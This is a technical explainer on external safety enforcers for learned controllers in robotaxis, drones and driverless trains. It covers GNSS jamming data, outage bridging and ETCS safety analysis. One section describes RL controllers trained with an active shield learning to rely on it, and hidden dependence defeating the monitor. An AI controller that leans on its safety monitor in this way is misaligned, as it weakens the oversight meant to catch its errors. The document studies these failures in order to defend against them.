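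EASA has not finished adapting its methods to SORA 2.5. Its undated status table, *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS*, lists the flight termination method as adopted for SORA 2.0 and the methods for low and medium containment under SORA 2.5 as "ongoing".

EASA also left out the detailed cybersecurity requirements in the JARUS version because it considered them disproportionate, but it still stresses vulnerability assessments, particularly for operations above SAIL III. An attack can also be a common cause of failure. If the controller and the enforcer accept updates through the same account, an attacker with one stolen password may be able to change both.

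### Training a controller with the enforcer switched on

Even if the hardware is fully separate, the enforcer can change how often the controller needs it to intervene. This can happen in reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Developers sometimes run an enforcer, which researchers call a shield, during this training to replace unsafe actions with safe ones.

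In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues described two ways to score an unsafe action that the shield replaces. If the controller gets the normal reward for the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. If it gets a penalty, it can learn to avoid that action, but isn't guaranteed to. In both cases, the shield therefore has to stay on after training.

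*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether controllers trained with an active safety system come to rely on it, and found that they sometimes do. The effect depended on the training method, so a developer can't assume that a particular controller has avoided it.

In a hypothetical example, a delivery vehicle approaches its boundary once an hour. A controller trained without an enforcer turns back by itself 99 times in 100, which gives the 0.01 demands an hour used earlier. A controller trained with an enforcer and no penalty turns back by itself only 90 times in 100, which gives 0.1 demands an hour. The vehicle therefore leaves its area ten times as often, even though the enforcer is equally reliable in both cases.

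Training can also create a common cause of failure. If the controller receives the enforcer's warning signal as an input, it may learn to turn back when the warning comes and rely less on the street signs and junctions it would otherwise have used. If the satellite position then drifts 60 metres inward, the controller gets no warning and drives on across the boundary, and the same position error keeps the enforcer from braking.

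To find this dependence, the team has to test the controller with the warning missing or late. A wiring inspection would not reveal it, because the warning line may run only from the enforcer to the controller, with no path for a fault to travel back, and so pass every check for segregation.

Developers can reduce the risk by penalising interventions during training and by withholding the warning in a random share of the runs. They should also measure the demand rate in a simulator, with an enforcer that only records when it would have intervened. If the penalty is too large, the controller may start to avoid permitted streets near the boundary.

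The developer has to measure the demand rate again after every retraining, because retraining can change it even if the enforcer stays the same. About 300 simulated hours without a demand would support a rate below 0.01 an hour at 95 per cent confidence, provided the simulated routes approach the boundary as often as the real ones do.

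## Operating when the reference is unavailable

A tunnel, a jammer or a broken transmitter can cut off an enforcer's reference, even if the enforcer is fully separate from the learned controller. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do during an outage. Stopping the vehicle protects the boundary, but the vehicle then has to stop every time the reference is lost. If the enforcer lets the vehicle continue, passengers reach their destinations, but only the learned controller keeps the vehicle inside its area until the reference returns.

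Autogo's robotaxis in Abu Dhabi keep driving when GPS is unreliable. In March 2026, when the Iran war disrupted satellite positioning across the Gulf, the company told The National (2026) that its vehicles discard false GPS signals and track their position with cameras and lidar (laser ranging). This is reasonable for a taxi with a safety officer on board, as there was when The National's reporter rode in one. But an enforcer can't do the same, because it exists to guard against errors in those sensors.

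The vehicle in the independence example, which made 0.01 demands an hour, left its area once in a million hours. If the reference is missing 0.1 per cent of the time and the vehicle keeps driving, it leaves about once in 91,000 hours. This assumes outages and demands are unrelated. The rate will be higher if jamming that blocks the reference also misleads the controller.

### One long outage or a thousand short ones

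A reference with 99.9 per cent availability can be unavailable for 8.76 hours a year. That could be one outage lasting a whole working day, or about 1,050 outages of 30 seconds each, nearly three a day.

The table assumes that a vehicle runs all year and needs five minutes to restart after each stop. The last column also assumes that the enforcer can keep the vehicle safely inside the boundary for 30 seconds without the reference.

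| Outages in a year | Enforcer stops at once | Enforcer can bridge 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8.76 hours | 1 stop, 8.8 hours lost | 1 stop, 8.8 hours lost |
| 105 of 5 minutes | 105 stops, 17.5 hours lost | 105 stops, 16.6 hours lost |
| 1,050 of 30 seconds | 1,050 stops, 96 hours lost | No stops |

All three rows have the same availability. Without bridging, the short outages cause by far the most downtime, because each restart takes ten times as long as the outage. Bridging eliminates this downtime but doesn't reduce the downtime from the long outage. A developer therefore needs to know how long outages last, and preferably where they happen. If most of the 30-second outages occur at one junction between tall buildings, a few road tags there might remove them.

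### How long motion sensors can bridge a gap

When the reference disappears, the enforcer can start from the last good position and add up the vehicle's movement since then. An accelerometer with a constant error makes the calculated speed drift steadily, so the position error grows with the square of the time:

position error = ½ × accelerometer error × time²

Suppose a vehicle drives parallel to the boundary at 15 metres a second and 40.5 metres inside it. The margin calculated earlier for that speed was 35.5 metres, so the vehicle has 5 metres to spare. With an accelerometer error of 0.0098 m/s², a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the spare margin lasts for this long:

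time = √(2 × 5 ÷ 0.0098) ≈ 32 seconds

| Time without the reference | Error of 0.0098 m/s² | Error of 0.00098 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| 32 seconds | 5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 1.8 m |
| 5 minutes | 441 m | 44 m |
| 20 minutes | 7.1 km | 706 m |

Because of the square, a sensor that is ten times better extends the 32 seconds only to about 101.

Even 32 seconds is optimistic. If the receiver's time to alert is six seconds, the enforcer has to start from a fix at least six seconds old, which leaves at most 26 seconds. The vehicle covers 480 metres in 32 seconds, and a heading error of half a degree over that distance shifts the calculated position sideways by another 4 metres. If the sensor tilts by 0.06 degrees more than the enforcer assumes, gravity alone can produce the whole error of 0.0098 m/s².

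For distance along the road, the enforcer can use the wheel count instead. If the count is accurate to 2 per cent, its error can reach 5 metres after 250 metres of driving. Slowing down delays this, since 250 metres takes 17 seconds at 15 metres a second but 50 seconds at 5 metres a second. When the vehicle stands still, the enforcer can also reset the accelerometer's drifting speed estimate to zero, but it can't remove the position error that has already built up.

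The enforcer should calculate the bridging time from the vehicle's position instead of using a fixed timer. With the less accurate sensor, a vehicle that stays 100 metres inside the boundary has 64.5 metres to spare and could continue for almost two minutes, while one that stays a kilometre inside could continue for about seven. In a large district, most vehicles could drive through a short outage, and only those near the edge would have to brake.

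### Satellite interference in 2025 and 2026

Deliberate interference can last much longer than the gap under a bridge. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that it will persist for the foreseeable future. (GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems, and EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic across Europe.)

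The most consistent counts of GPS losses come from equipment on aircraft rather than pilots' reports, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects this data from its members. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a rise from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* gives a larger increase, 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024, but this is for total losses, so it probably also reflects the growing number of flights in the data.

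EASA's list of affected regions includes the Baltic, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East and the Arctic, and IATA has found problems as far away as Delhi, Cape Town and Brasília. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights around the Baltic between January and April 2025. The six countries blamed Russia for the interference, which affected more than 27 per cent of the region's flights in April.

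Trends in reported satellite navigation interference differ between countries. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 495 in all of 2024, according to Polskie Radio. Latvia's air traffic service registered 510 cases from January to May 2026, which BB.LV's *GPS Interference in Latvia Decreases, but the Problem Remains Significant* (2026) describes as 4.5 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The Finnish transport agency's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), a page it has since updated, lists 1,704 aviation reports for 2025 and 940 for the first four months of 2026.

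Reports can also miss events. On November 9, 2026, interference over the North Sea lasted about 20 minutes. An analyst who reconstructed the event estimated that it affected around 140 airliners, but Britain's air traffic control provider had no reports from pilots, according to London Business News' *Russian warship suspected of jamming 140 planes off UK coast*. Investigators have not established the source. Seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam did report problems, and all landed safely using other systems (IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026)).

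The worst figures at sea come from the Gulf. On March 11, 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz and neighbouring waters, affecting several hundred vessels and other maritime assets. JMIC (2026) advised crews to check their GPS positions against radar and visual bearings. It also noted that interference in the strait lasted several hours during an episode in May 2025.

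Satellite interference can disrupt more than positioning. Aircraft have lost satellite-guided approaches and received false warnings to pull up from terrain. The Finnish agency Traficom warns that a ship's radar display may start to rotate during interference if it takes its heading from a satellite-based compass. An enforcer's designers should check any backup they choose for a similar hidden dependence on satellite signals.

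A receiver may also stay unusable after the interference ends. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. With such a receiver, 20 minutes of jamming could leave an enforcer without its reference for 50 minutes. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect a new standard to require receivers to recover once the aircraft has left the affected area. Consultation on the standard is due in 2026 or 2027.

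These counts probably overstate the problem for road vehicles. According to Traficom, jamming that protects sites in a conflict zone can reach aircraft and ships several hundred kilometres away, but on the ground it reaches dozens of kilometres at most, and only in open terrain. The agency received five reports of interference on land in 2024 and found that each had another cause.

Satellite outages also happen in cities. On the evening of December 17, 2025, interference suppressed civilian satellite signals in parts of Nanjing, China, and phones showed their users in lakes or under bridges (Chen and Meng, 2026, *从南京到霍尔木兹*, "From Nanjing to Hormuz"). Traficom also regularly detects small illegal jammers that drivers carry to hide their location, with a range of tens to hundreds of metres. If a car with a 100-metre jammer passes a shuttle in the opposite direction at a combined speed of 30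 metres a second, the shuttle is in range for about seven seconds, a gap that motion sensors can easily cover. If the same car is next to the shuttle in a traffic jam, the outage may last half an hour.

### When stopping is the greater danger

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that some stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and that one video appeared to show a resulting collision. The incident shows what can happen when vehicles simply stop, but it is not evidence about lost positioning, because the police blamed a "system failure" and the cause was still under investigation (Reuters, 2026).

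On a busy road, the enforcer could use its bridging time as a deadline. When the reference disappears, the enforcer calculates how long the motion sensors can keep the position error within the spare margin and sends that time to the learned controller, which can use its cameras to look for a shoulder or a side street. The controller chooses where to stop but cannot extend the deadline. If the vehicle is still moving when the time runs out, the enforcer brakes in the lane. At 15 metres a second, a 26-second deadline gives the controller 390 metres to find a place to stop, so it will often fail where lay-bys are a kilometre apart.

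Tunnels are easier to plan for because the outage always happens in the same place. If a tunnel has no intermediate exits and both ends are well inside the permitted area, the vehicle can't leave the area from within the tunnel, so the enforcer can let it drive through without a position. The enforcer should require a good fix just before the entrance, and another fix or a road tag soon after the exit. If jamming starts before the entrance, it is better to stop the vehicle outside, where other traffic and rescue crews can get past more easily. A tunnel that forks underground needs tags at the fork.

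An aircraft in flight can't stop. The airliners over the Netherlands had other navigation systems and help from air traffic controllers, but a small drone usually has neither. A multirotor can hover, but without a position it may drift with the wind, so it is usually better to land at once. Descending from 30 metres at 2 metres a second takes 15 seconds, during which the accelerometer error above adds about 1 metre. From 120 metres it takes a minute and the error reaches 18 metres, so a drone that flies high needs a wider margin.

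### The San Francisco stoppages

Stopping becomes more dangerous when a whole fleet does it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped and blocked traffic, and Waymo had to suspend its service.

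Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Positioning did not fail, but so many vehicles asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the vehicles to their depots in waves.

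The explanation is plausible, but Waymo was slow to disclose the scale of the problem. At a hearing in January, it refused to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). According to a summary of a later city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles manually. At least three had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires.

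A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. In a hypothetical example, 50 remote workers each handle one request a minute for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles. On a normal day, each vehicle asks for help about every 100 minutes, which makes ten requests a minute, and hardly any vehicle has to wait. During a power cut, each vehicle needs help after every ten minutes of driving. That would make 100 requests a minute if none had to wait, but the workers can answer only 50. As a result, about half the fleet is standing still at any moment, and each vehicle waits about ten minutes per request.

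Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. The company's remedy was to give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", meaning with fewer confirmation requests. The service improves because the driving software makes more decisions without outside confirmation, which is much the same trade-off as operating when the reference is missing.

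An enforcer could cause a similar backlog. If a person had to release the brakes after every lost reference, as suggested earlier for stops at the boundary, a 20-minute burst of jamming could leave 1,000 vehicles waiting. If a vehicle stopped only because the reference was missing, it would be better to let it restart automatically once the reference has been consistent for a minute or so and the position is clearly inside the area. Vehicles that stopped because they were too close to the boundary should still wait for a person. There will normally be far fewer of them, so the workers can reach them sooner.

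The operator can also reduce the number of vehicles that stop in traffic. When several vehicles in one district lose their signal within a minute, interference is more likely than a broken receiver. The operator can then stop sending vehicles into the district and direct those with bridging time left to parking places. This requires a working data link, and the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks. The vehicles therefore need stored instructions in case no message arrives.

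### Second references and who maintains them

The most direct remedy is a second reference that does not fail together with the first. If two references each have an availability of 99.9 per cent and their outages are independent, both are unavailable for only about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the outages affect both, this rises to about 53 minutes. A second satellite system is a poor choice because a strong jammer can block both at once.

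| Remedy | Main cost | Who must maintain it | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better motion sensors | Equipment in every vehicle | Vehicle operator | Outages of more than a few minutes near the boundary |
| Local radio transmitters | Masts, power and surveys in each district | Site owner, or a contractor for the city | Power cuts, unless the masts have batteries |
| Road tags | Many small parts, and road closures to install them | Highway department | Streets without tags |
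| Mobile-network positioning | New receivers, little new infrastructure | Mobile operator | Power cuts and some timing failures |
| Low-orbit satellites | A large constellation, shared by many users | Satellite operator | Some faults in existing satellite systems |
| Signal coverage as part of the ODD | Surveys, and the loss of some streets | Vehicle operator | Interference that starts during a trip |

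Positioning from mobile networks seems cheap because the masts already exist. *When 5G networks bolster satellite navigation* (Seibo, 2025) describes a method that merges 5G and satellite signals into one position and improves accuracy among tall buildings. Merging the signals is a drawback for an enforcer because it leaves no separate positions to compare. Chen and Meng also point out that mobile networks depend on precise timing, which they often get from satellites, so a long satellite outage could eventually degrade mobile positioning too.

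Satellites in low orbits are closer to the ground, so their signals arrive stronger and are harder to jam. But Chen and Meng cite research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found many designs rely on ordinary satellite positioning to determine the low satellites' own orbits and time. Such a system should still help against a jammer near the vehicle, because the jammer would probably not disturb receivers in orbit. It would protect less reliably against a fault in GPS or Galileo itself.

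The main difficulty with tags and local radio is maintaining them over the long term. Suppose a 10-kilometre shuttle route has a tag every 20 metres in each direction, or 1,000 tags in total. If 2 per cent of them, or 20, fail each year and each failure blocks the route until someone replaces the tag, each repair must take no more than about 26 minutes to keep the route open 99.9 per cent of the time. If repairs take two days, the route will be blocked for about 40 days a year. The operator can let the shuttle pass a single missing tag where there is no side street, but the shuttle could then travel twice as far before the enforcer brakes.

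The shuttle needs far fewer tags if they only correct the motion sensors during satellite outages. With a 2 per cent wheel error and 5 metres of spare margin, one tag every 250 metres along the road is enough, or 80 for the same route. The shuttle would need them only where reception is poor, plus extra ones at junctions near the boundary.

Aviation already has a second reference in its older ground beacons, and the plan by EASA and EUROCONTROL relies on them as a backup. The plan has separate fields for each measure's owner and the organisations that must carry it out. For example, EUROCONTROL leads the work on beacon coverage, but the member states and their air traffic services have to act on it. According to the plan, interference has in very severe cases disrupted the inspection flights that calibrate the beacons. A local radio network for road vehicles could have the same weakness if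 its technicians survey the masts with satellite receivers.

Making signal coverage part of the ODD requires no new infrastructure. The operator surveys the streets and permits only those where, for instance, the reference is available 99.9 per cent of the time and no gap lasts longer than the motion sensors can bridge. The enforcer can check this condition with the same map it uses for the boundary. But this restriction may exclude the city centre, where most passengers want to go. The operator also has to repeat the survey when new buildings go up, and a survey cannot predict jamming.

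Airlines deal with that last problem by checking interference warnings before departure and confirming that a route without satellite guidance is available. A shuttle operator could similarly close a district when a warning arrives and keep vehicles out of any street where an outage would force them to stop in a live lane. For a street that depends on tags, the highway department should agree in writing on who will replace dead tags and how quickly. If it will not, the operator should leave that street out of the ODD.

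## A worked case of driverless trains under European train control

Railways have long used separate systems to stop a train whose driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. On many European lines, that system is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Its onboard unit takes its reference from beacons and radio messages, and it can apply the brakes by itself. Several projects aim to replace the driver with automation and keep ETCS as the enforcer. ETCS is probably the most mature enforcer of this kind, and a European safety analysis has examined which of the automation's failures it can cover.

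### How a train gets permission to move

In normal running, an ETCS train needs a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point on the track. In Level 2, the version that sends authorities by radio, the process has four steps.

1. The train reports its position to a radio block centre, a computer that manages a stretch of line.
2. The interlocking, the system that controls points and signals, locks the points on the route and checks that no other train is on it.
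3. The radio block centre sends the authority, together with the speed limits and gradients up to its end.
4. The train's ETCS unit calculates how fast the train may go at each point and monitors its speed and position.

In Level 1, trackside equipment such as beacons transmits the authority, so a train has to reach that equipment to get a new one. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from ERA, the EU's railway agency, lists beacons, cable loops and radio as the links between track and train.

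A movement authority covers a limited stretch of track, often a few kilometres, and the train may not go further until it receives a new one. A geofence permits driving across a whole district until somebody changes the map. This difference matters most when communication fails, because the train must stop at the end of its authority, while a geofenced vehicle can keep driving on an outdated map.

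### Finding the position between beacons

The beacons, called balises, lie between the rails. Most have no power supply and draw their energy from a passing train's antenna. The balise then transmits its identity and any other data it holds. EIM's *Control Command and Signalling* (2021), from an association of railway infrastructure managers, lists two tasks for the onboard unit: measuring the distance travelled and locating the train in a coordinate system based on the balises. The train's position is therefore something like "400 metres past balise group 313".

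Between balises, the unit relies mainly on wheel sensors, and its position estimate becomes less certain. Wilhelm (2019), in *Partial Implementation of CR782 in Switzerland*, explains that the unit calculates an interval around the estimated position from two sources of error, the location accuracy of the last relevant balise group and the possible error in the measured distance. The real front of the train should always be inside this interval.

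ETCS specifications allow the measured distance to be off by up to 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance travelled since the last balise. If the balise's own location is accurate to within 5 metres, the train's position is uncertain by 10 metres in each direction just after the balise, 35 metres after half a kilometre and 60 metres after a kilometre. The uncertainty drops back to 10 metres at the next balise.

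Engineers are working on a continuous alternative. *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025), from the EU's railway research partnership, Europe's Rail, defines new performance criteria for train positioning with advanced sensors. In *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues describe a positioning system of this kind that combines satellites with motion sensors. They think balises and wheel measurement may not be enough for driverless trains. Satellites would give the train an absolute position between balises, but their signals can be reflected or jammed. Balises largely avoid these problems because the train reads them from directly above.

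### When the brakes come on

The onboard unit calculates two curves backwards from the end of the authority. openETCS's *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* lists them as the emergency brake deceleration curve and the emergency brake intervention curve. The first gives, for each point, the highest speed from which full emergency braking would still stop the train in time. The second lies further from the end of the authority because the brakes need time to build up. If the train crosses the second curve, the unit applies the emergency brake.

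The same margin formula applies here, with the wheel-measurement error in place of the satellite error bound. Suppose a train travels at 40 metres a second (144 km/h), can brake at 0.8 m/s² in an emergency, needs 3 seconds to reach full braking and has travelled a kilometre since its last balise.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position uncertainty | 10 m + 5% of 1,000 m | 60 m |
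| Reaction | 40 × 3 s | 120 m |
| Braking | 40² ÷ (2 × 0.8 m/s²) | 1,000 m |
| Total | | 1,180 m |

The unit calculates braking from the furthest forward position in the interval, so it brakes when the train's estimated position is 1,180 metres before the limit. If the train passes a balise first, that distance shrinks by 50 metres. A downhill gradient of 1 per cent adds about 143 metres of braking distance, which is why the authority includes gradients. Before the train reaches the emergency curve, the unit warns the driver and, on many trains, applies the gentler service brake.

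### A missed balise or a lost radio link

ETCS usually sends the train the identity of the next balise group and the distance to it. The onboard unit then looks for the group within a window that allows for uncertainty in the train's position. If it doesn't detect the group there, it makes an emergency stop, applies the service brake or does nothing, depending on what the trackside engineers have specified. If it misses two announced groups in a row, it applies the service brake whatever they specified, since its own antenna may be faulty.

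With "no reaction", the train continues and the interval keeps growing. Two kilometres after the last balise, the uncertainty is 110 metres, so the unit would brake 50 metres earlier than in the example. Despite the missed balise, the train still stops within its authority as long as the wheel error stays within its limits. However, the unit cannot detect that the train has missed an unannounced balise, such as one placed at short notice for a temporary speed restriction.

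A train that loses radio contact keeps its current authority. It can drive to the end of that authority but gets no extension, so the braking curve will stop it there at the latest. The interlocking keeps the route locked in the meantime. The remaining danger is that the control centre can no longer shorten the authority, for example after a landslide. The infrastructure manager can therefore set a maximum time without a valid message and choose what happens when that time runs out. With a limit of 20 seconds and a service brake reaction, the train in the example would travel 800 metres before it started to brake.

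A road operator could copy the railway by permitting a vehicle to drive one street at a time instead of throughout a whole district, but the vehicle would then stop in traffic whenever its data link failed for long enough.

### What the Europe's Rail analysis assumes

In *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail D8.3), Foreste and Viacava (2025) worked out how often each function of a driverless train can be allowed to fail if the European Train Control System (ETCS) and other systems act as safeguards. The analysis, last revised in December 2025, covers trains with an attendant but no driver (grade of automation 3, or GoA3) and trains with no operating staff on board (GoA4).

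The automation has four modules. The driving module controls traction, braking and doors. A processing module responds to incidents in place of the driver, and a repository stores route and mission data. The fourth module is perception, which D8.3 leaves to a separate analysis. Foreste and Viacava base their targets on what each function does, so the targets apply whether or not a supplier builds the function with machine learning.

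They allow GoA3 and GoA4 running only in two ETCS modes. In Full Supervision, the onboard unit has all the data it needs to supervise the train up to the end of its movement authority. In On Sight mode, the unit still supervises speed and distance, but the track ahead may be occupied, so a person or a system has to watch for obstacles. Other modes give the unit less information and leave more to the driver, so they make no sense for a driverless train.

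For each function, the analysis follows roughly these steps.

1. The team takes one output, such as the request to open the doors, and asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early, too late or sent when it shouldn't be.
2. It follows the effect from the module to the train and the railway, and determines the worst credible accident.
3. It sets an initial tolerable failure rate. A failure that could kill several people may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in a billion hours. The figure is 10⁻⁷ if at least one person could die.
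4. It looks for barriers outside the automation, such as ETCS, a staff check or an interlock on the doors, and relaxes the rate to reflect the protection they provide.
5. It converts the final rate into a safety integrity level (SIL), which determines how rigorously the supplier must develop the function.

The lowest level, Basic Integrity, applies to a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or more. Each step up from SIL 1 to SIL 4 lowers the tolerable rate by a factor of ten.

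One entry in the list of barriers credits the onboard ETCS unit with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in the two permitted modes. This rate applies only to the function in which the driving module determines its maximum speed. Other entries also rely on ETCS to prevent overspeed but give no figure. The analysis cites UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), the industry specification for the system, so the credit rests on an established certification regime. The same figure would be much harder to justify for a new road enforcer.

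The analysis assumes that all barriers are fully independent of the three modules analysed. Its result depends heavily on this assumption, as the earlier common-cause calculation shows. Suppose the driving module tries to exceed its limits at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the strictest rate within Basic Integrity. If more than one in 10,000 of these failures had a cause that also disabled ETCS, both would fail together at a rate above 10⁻⁹ an hour.

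Slippery rails may be such a cause. The analysis lists ETCS overspeed protection as a barrier for the function that manages low adhesion, and gives that function a final rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour. But wet leaves that make the automation brake too weakly can also lengthen the emergency stop. ETCS can allow for poor grip if the driver or trackside equipment reports it. On a driverless train, the report has to come from the trackside equipment or the automation.

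### The driving module does not qualify for the lowest level

The designers had assumed that the driving module would need only Basic Integrity. This is the cheapest level and would allow the same module to work in today's semi-automated trains, where a driver supervises it. Foreste and Viacava could not conclude that Basic Integrity is enough. In their final figures, seven of the module's 14 functions require a higher level.

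The table gives some of the results. The last row covers the processing module, and the other rows cover the driving module. The third column describes what ETCS itself can contribute, although other barriers also affect the figures.

| Function | Possible hazard | What ETCS can do | Tolerable failures an hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determine maximum speed | Limit is too high | Brake the train | No impact | None |
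| Open the doors | Doors open away from a platform | Nothing at present | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking | Traction force is too high | Limit speed, but not force | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | Train moves while people board | Brake after a short roll | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check departure conditions | Train starts to move too soon | Little, if the train has an authority | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
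| Monitor the train's systems | Train runs with a safety-critical fault | Little, for most faults | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

The first row is the best case for an external enforcer. If the module calculates a speed limit that is too high, ETCS brakes the train, so the analysis finds no impact on safety. But only three of the roughly 40 listed hazards directly concern excessive speed. Most of the others involve doors, boarding, coupling, fire, the horn or faults on the train. Many of these can occur while the train is stationary and well inside its movement authority.

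Door opening requires the highest level. The train's own control system already keeps the doors closed at speed and permits their release below 3 km/h, but it doesn't check whether there is a platform outside. Foreste and Viacava list a proposed barrier in which train protection would verify that the train is aligned with the platform. The external reference would then govern the doors as well as movement. This would need a balise close to the platform, because half a kilometre after the last balise the train's position is uncertain by 35 metres, more than the length of a typical carriage.

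The figures are best read as a first allocation, and Foreste and Viacava expect the rates to change after discussions with the designers. Some of the figures are uneven. The function that stops the train at the right place is allowed to fail more than once in 10,000 hours, even though the list links it to the same door hazard as the 10⁻⁹ function. Another function, which calculates operating speed, needs SIL 1 although ETCS protects against the overspeed it could cause. Some of this unevenness may be because different companies analysed different functions.

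They suggest three ways to keep the driving module at Basic Integrity: document existing barriers that the analysis missed, add independent barriers on the train, or let the processing module supervise the dangerous outputs. The last option would move much of the burden to the processing module, which would then need the higher integrity level. An earlier project had identified safety problems with the driving module, but its safety team had little contact with the designers beyond giving them the list of hazards, and some of the problems remained unresolved.

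### Hazards that braking can make worse

An enforcer that can only stop the vehicle can't protect against some hazards. Under current European rules, a passenger alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes after 10 seconds if the driver doesn't acknowledge it. The driver can override the brake and continue to a station. On an unattended train, the alarm might go to a control centre, but the connection may fail. Foreste and Viacava warn that braking automatically could then be dangerous, for instance if the train is in a tunnel or on fire.

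Railway fire standards call for a passenger train to keep running long enough to reach a safe place. The driving module has to provide the traction for this, and ETCS can't take over because it can stop a train but not drive it. A failure of the driving module could therefore leave passengers in a burning train. The analysis leaves open whether the driving module should meet a higher safety level or the processing module should take over traction during a fire.

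### Dependence between ETCS and the automation

The driving module takes its limits from the ETCS onboard unit, which sends it the permitted speed and the movement authority. The module uses these to estimate the ETCS braking curves and stay below them. This one-way dependence doesn't weaken ETCS as a barrier, because a fault in the driving module doesn't change the limits that ETCS enforces.

The driving module can't serve as a check on ETCS. If the trackside system sends a movement authority that is 500 metres too long, the module will drive to the wrong place and ETCS won't stop it. A human driver also follows the ETCS display but might notice a stationary train or a missing bridge. On a driverless train, only the perception system could do that, and D8.3 excludes that system.

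ETCS may also depend on the automated system. According to the analysis, ETCS completely controls overspeed, but a footnote limits this claim to cases in which the input data have been entered correctly. On a conventional train, the driver enters data such as length and braking performance. In the German AutomatedTrain project, the processing module enters the train data, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025).

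If the automation enters data that correspond to braking at 0.8 m/s² when the train can manage only 0.6 m/s², the train needs 1,333 metres to stop from 40 metres a second, instead of 1,000. It could therefore overrun its authority by up to 333 metres with ETCS working as designed. Foreste and Viacava propose that train protection should compare such parameters with values from another source, but they say this barrier does not yet exist. Until it does, an assessor should treat data entry by the automation as an exception to the assumed independence.

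### What the analysis leaves out

D8.3 excludes failures of perception and remote driving, as well as sabotage and cyberattacks. Its analysis also starts from individual functions, so it can miss hazards that arise from how a railway operates. Other teams are responsible for most of these subjects. Foreste and Viacava did not know whether anyone had planned to combine the results into a single safety case.

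The perception exclusion is particularly important in On Sight mode, where ETCS can limit the train's speed but doesn't establish that the track is clear. Avoiding a collision then depends on perception, which D8.3 doesn't assess. Even in Full Supervision, ETCS protects a train from other trains but not from a car on a level crossing. Gurnik and colleagues note that today's ETCS was not designed to detect obstacles. Their project therefore places an adaptation layer between ETCS and the automation. This layer can add restrictions for obstacles without changing the ETCS core.

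### What the driverless trials tested

The most detailed published results come from the Netherlands. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automated runs between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train covered about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes, in normal mixed traffic but without passengers. It followed timetables, coupled and uncoupled, and changed direction. A safety driver was on board throughout and had to intervene several times in the early tests.

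The trial did not meet D8.3's condition of running in ETCS Full Supervision or On Sight, because Dutch shunting yards have no ETCS trackside equipment. The train ran under the older national protection system, ATB, through adapters. The perception system detected lineside signals as well as obstacles, and an adapter passed limits from both to the driving software. Limits obtained this way are further from an external reference than a movement authority sent by radio. The test permits did not allow changes to the onboard ETCS computer, so the team had to add its own functions outside that computer.

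The obstacle detection worked well in the yard, where the speed limit is 20 km/h. In the static tests, the stereo camera reliably detected a person up to about 50 metres away. Braakman and colleagues calculated that the train could stop within this distance from 34 km/h, allowing one second for reaction, but would need 247 metres from 80 km/h. By the same figures, a train at 80 km/h would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached a person first detected at 50 metres. They give the highest test speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in others, so for part of the route the train relied on the track being clear.

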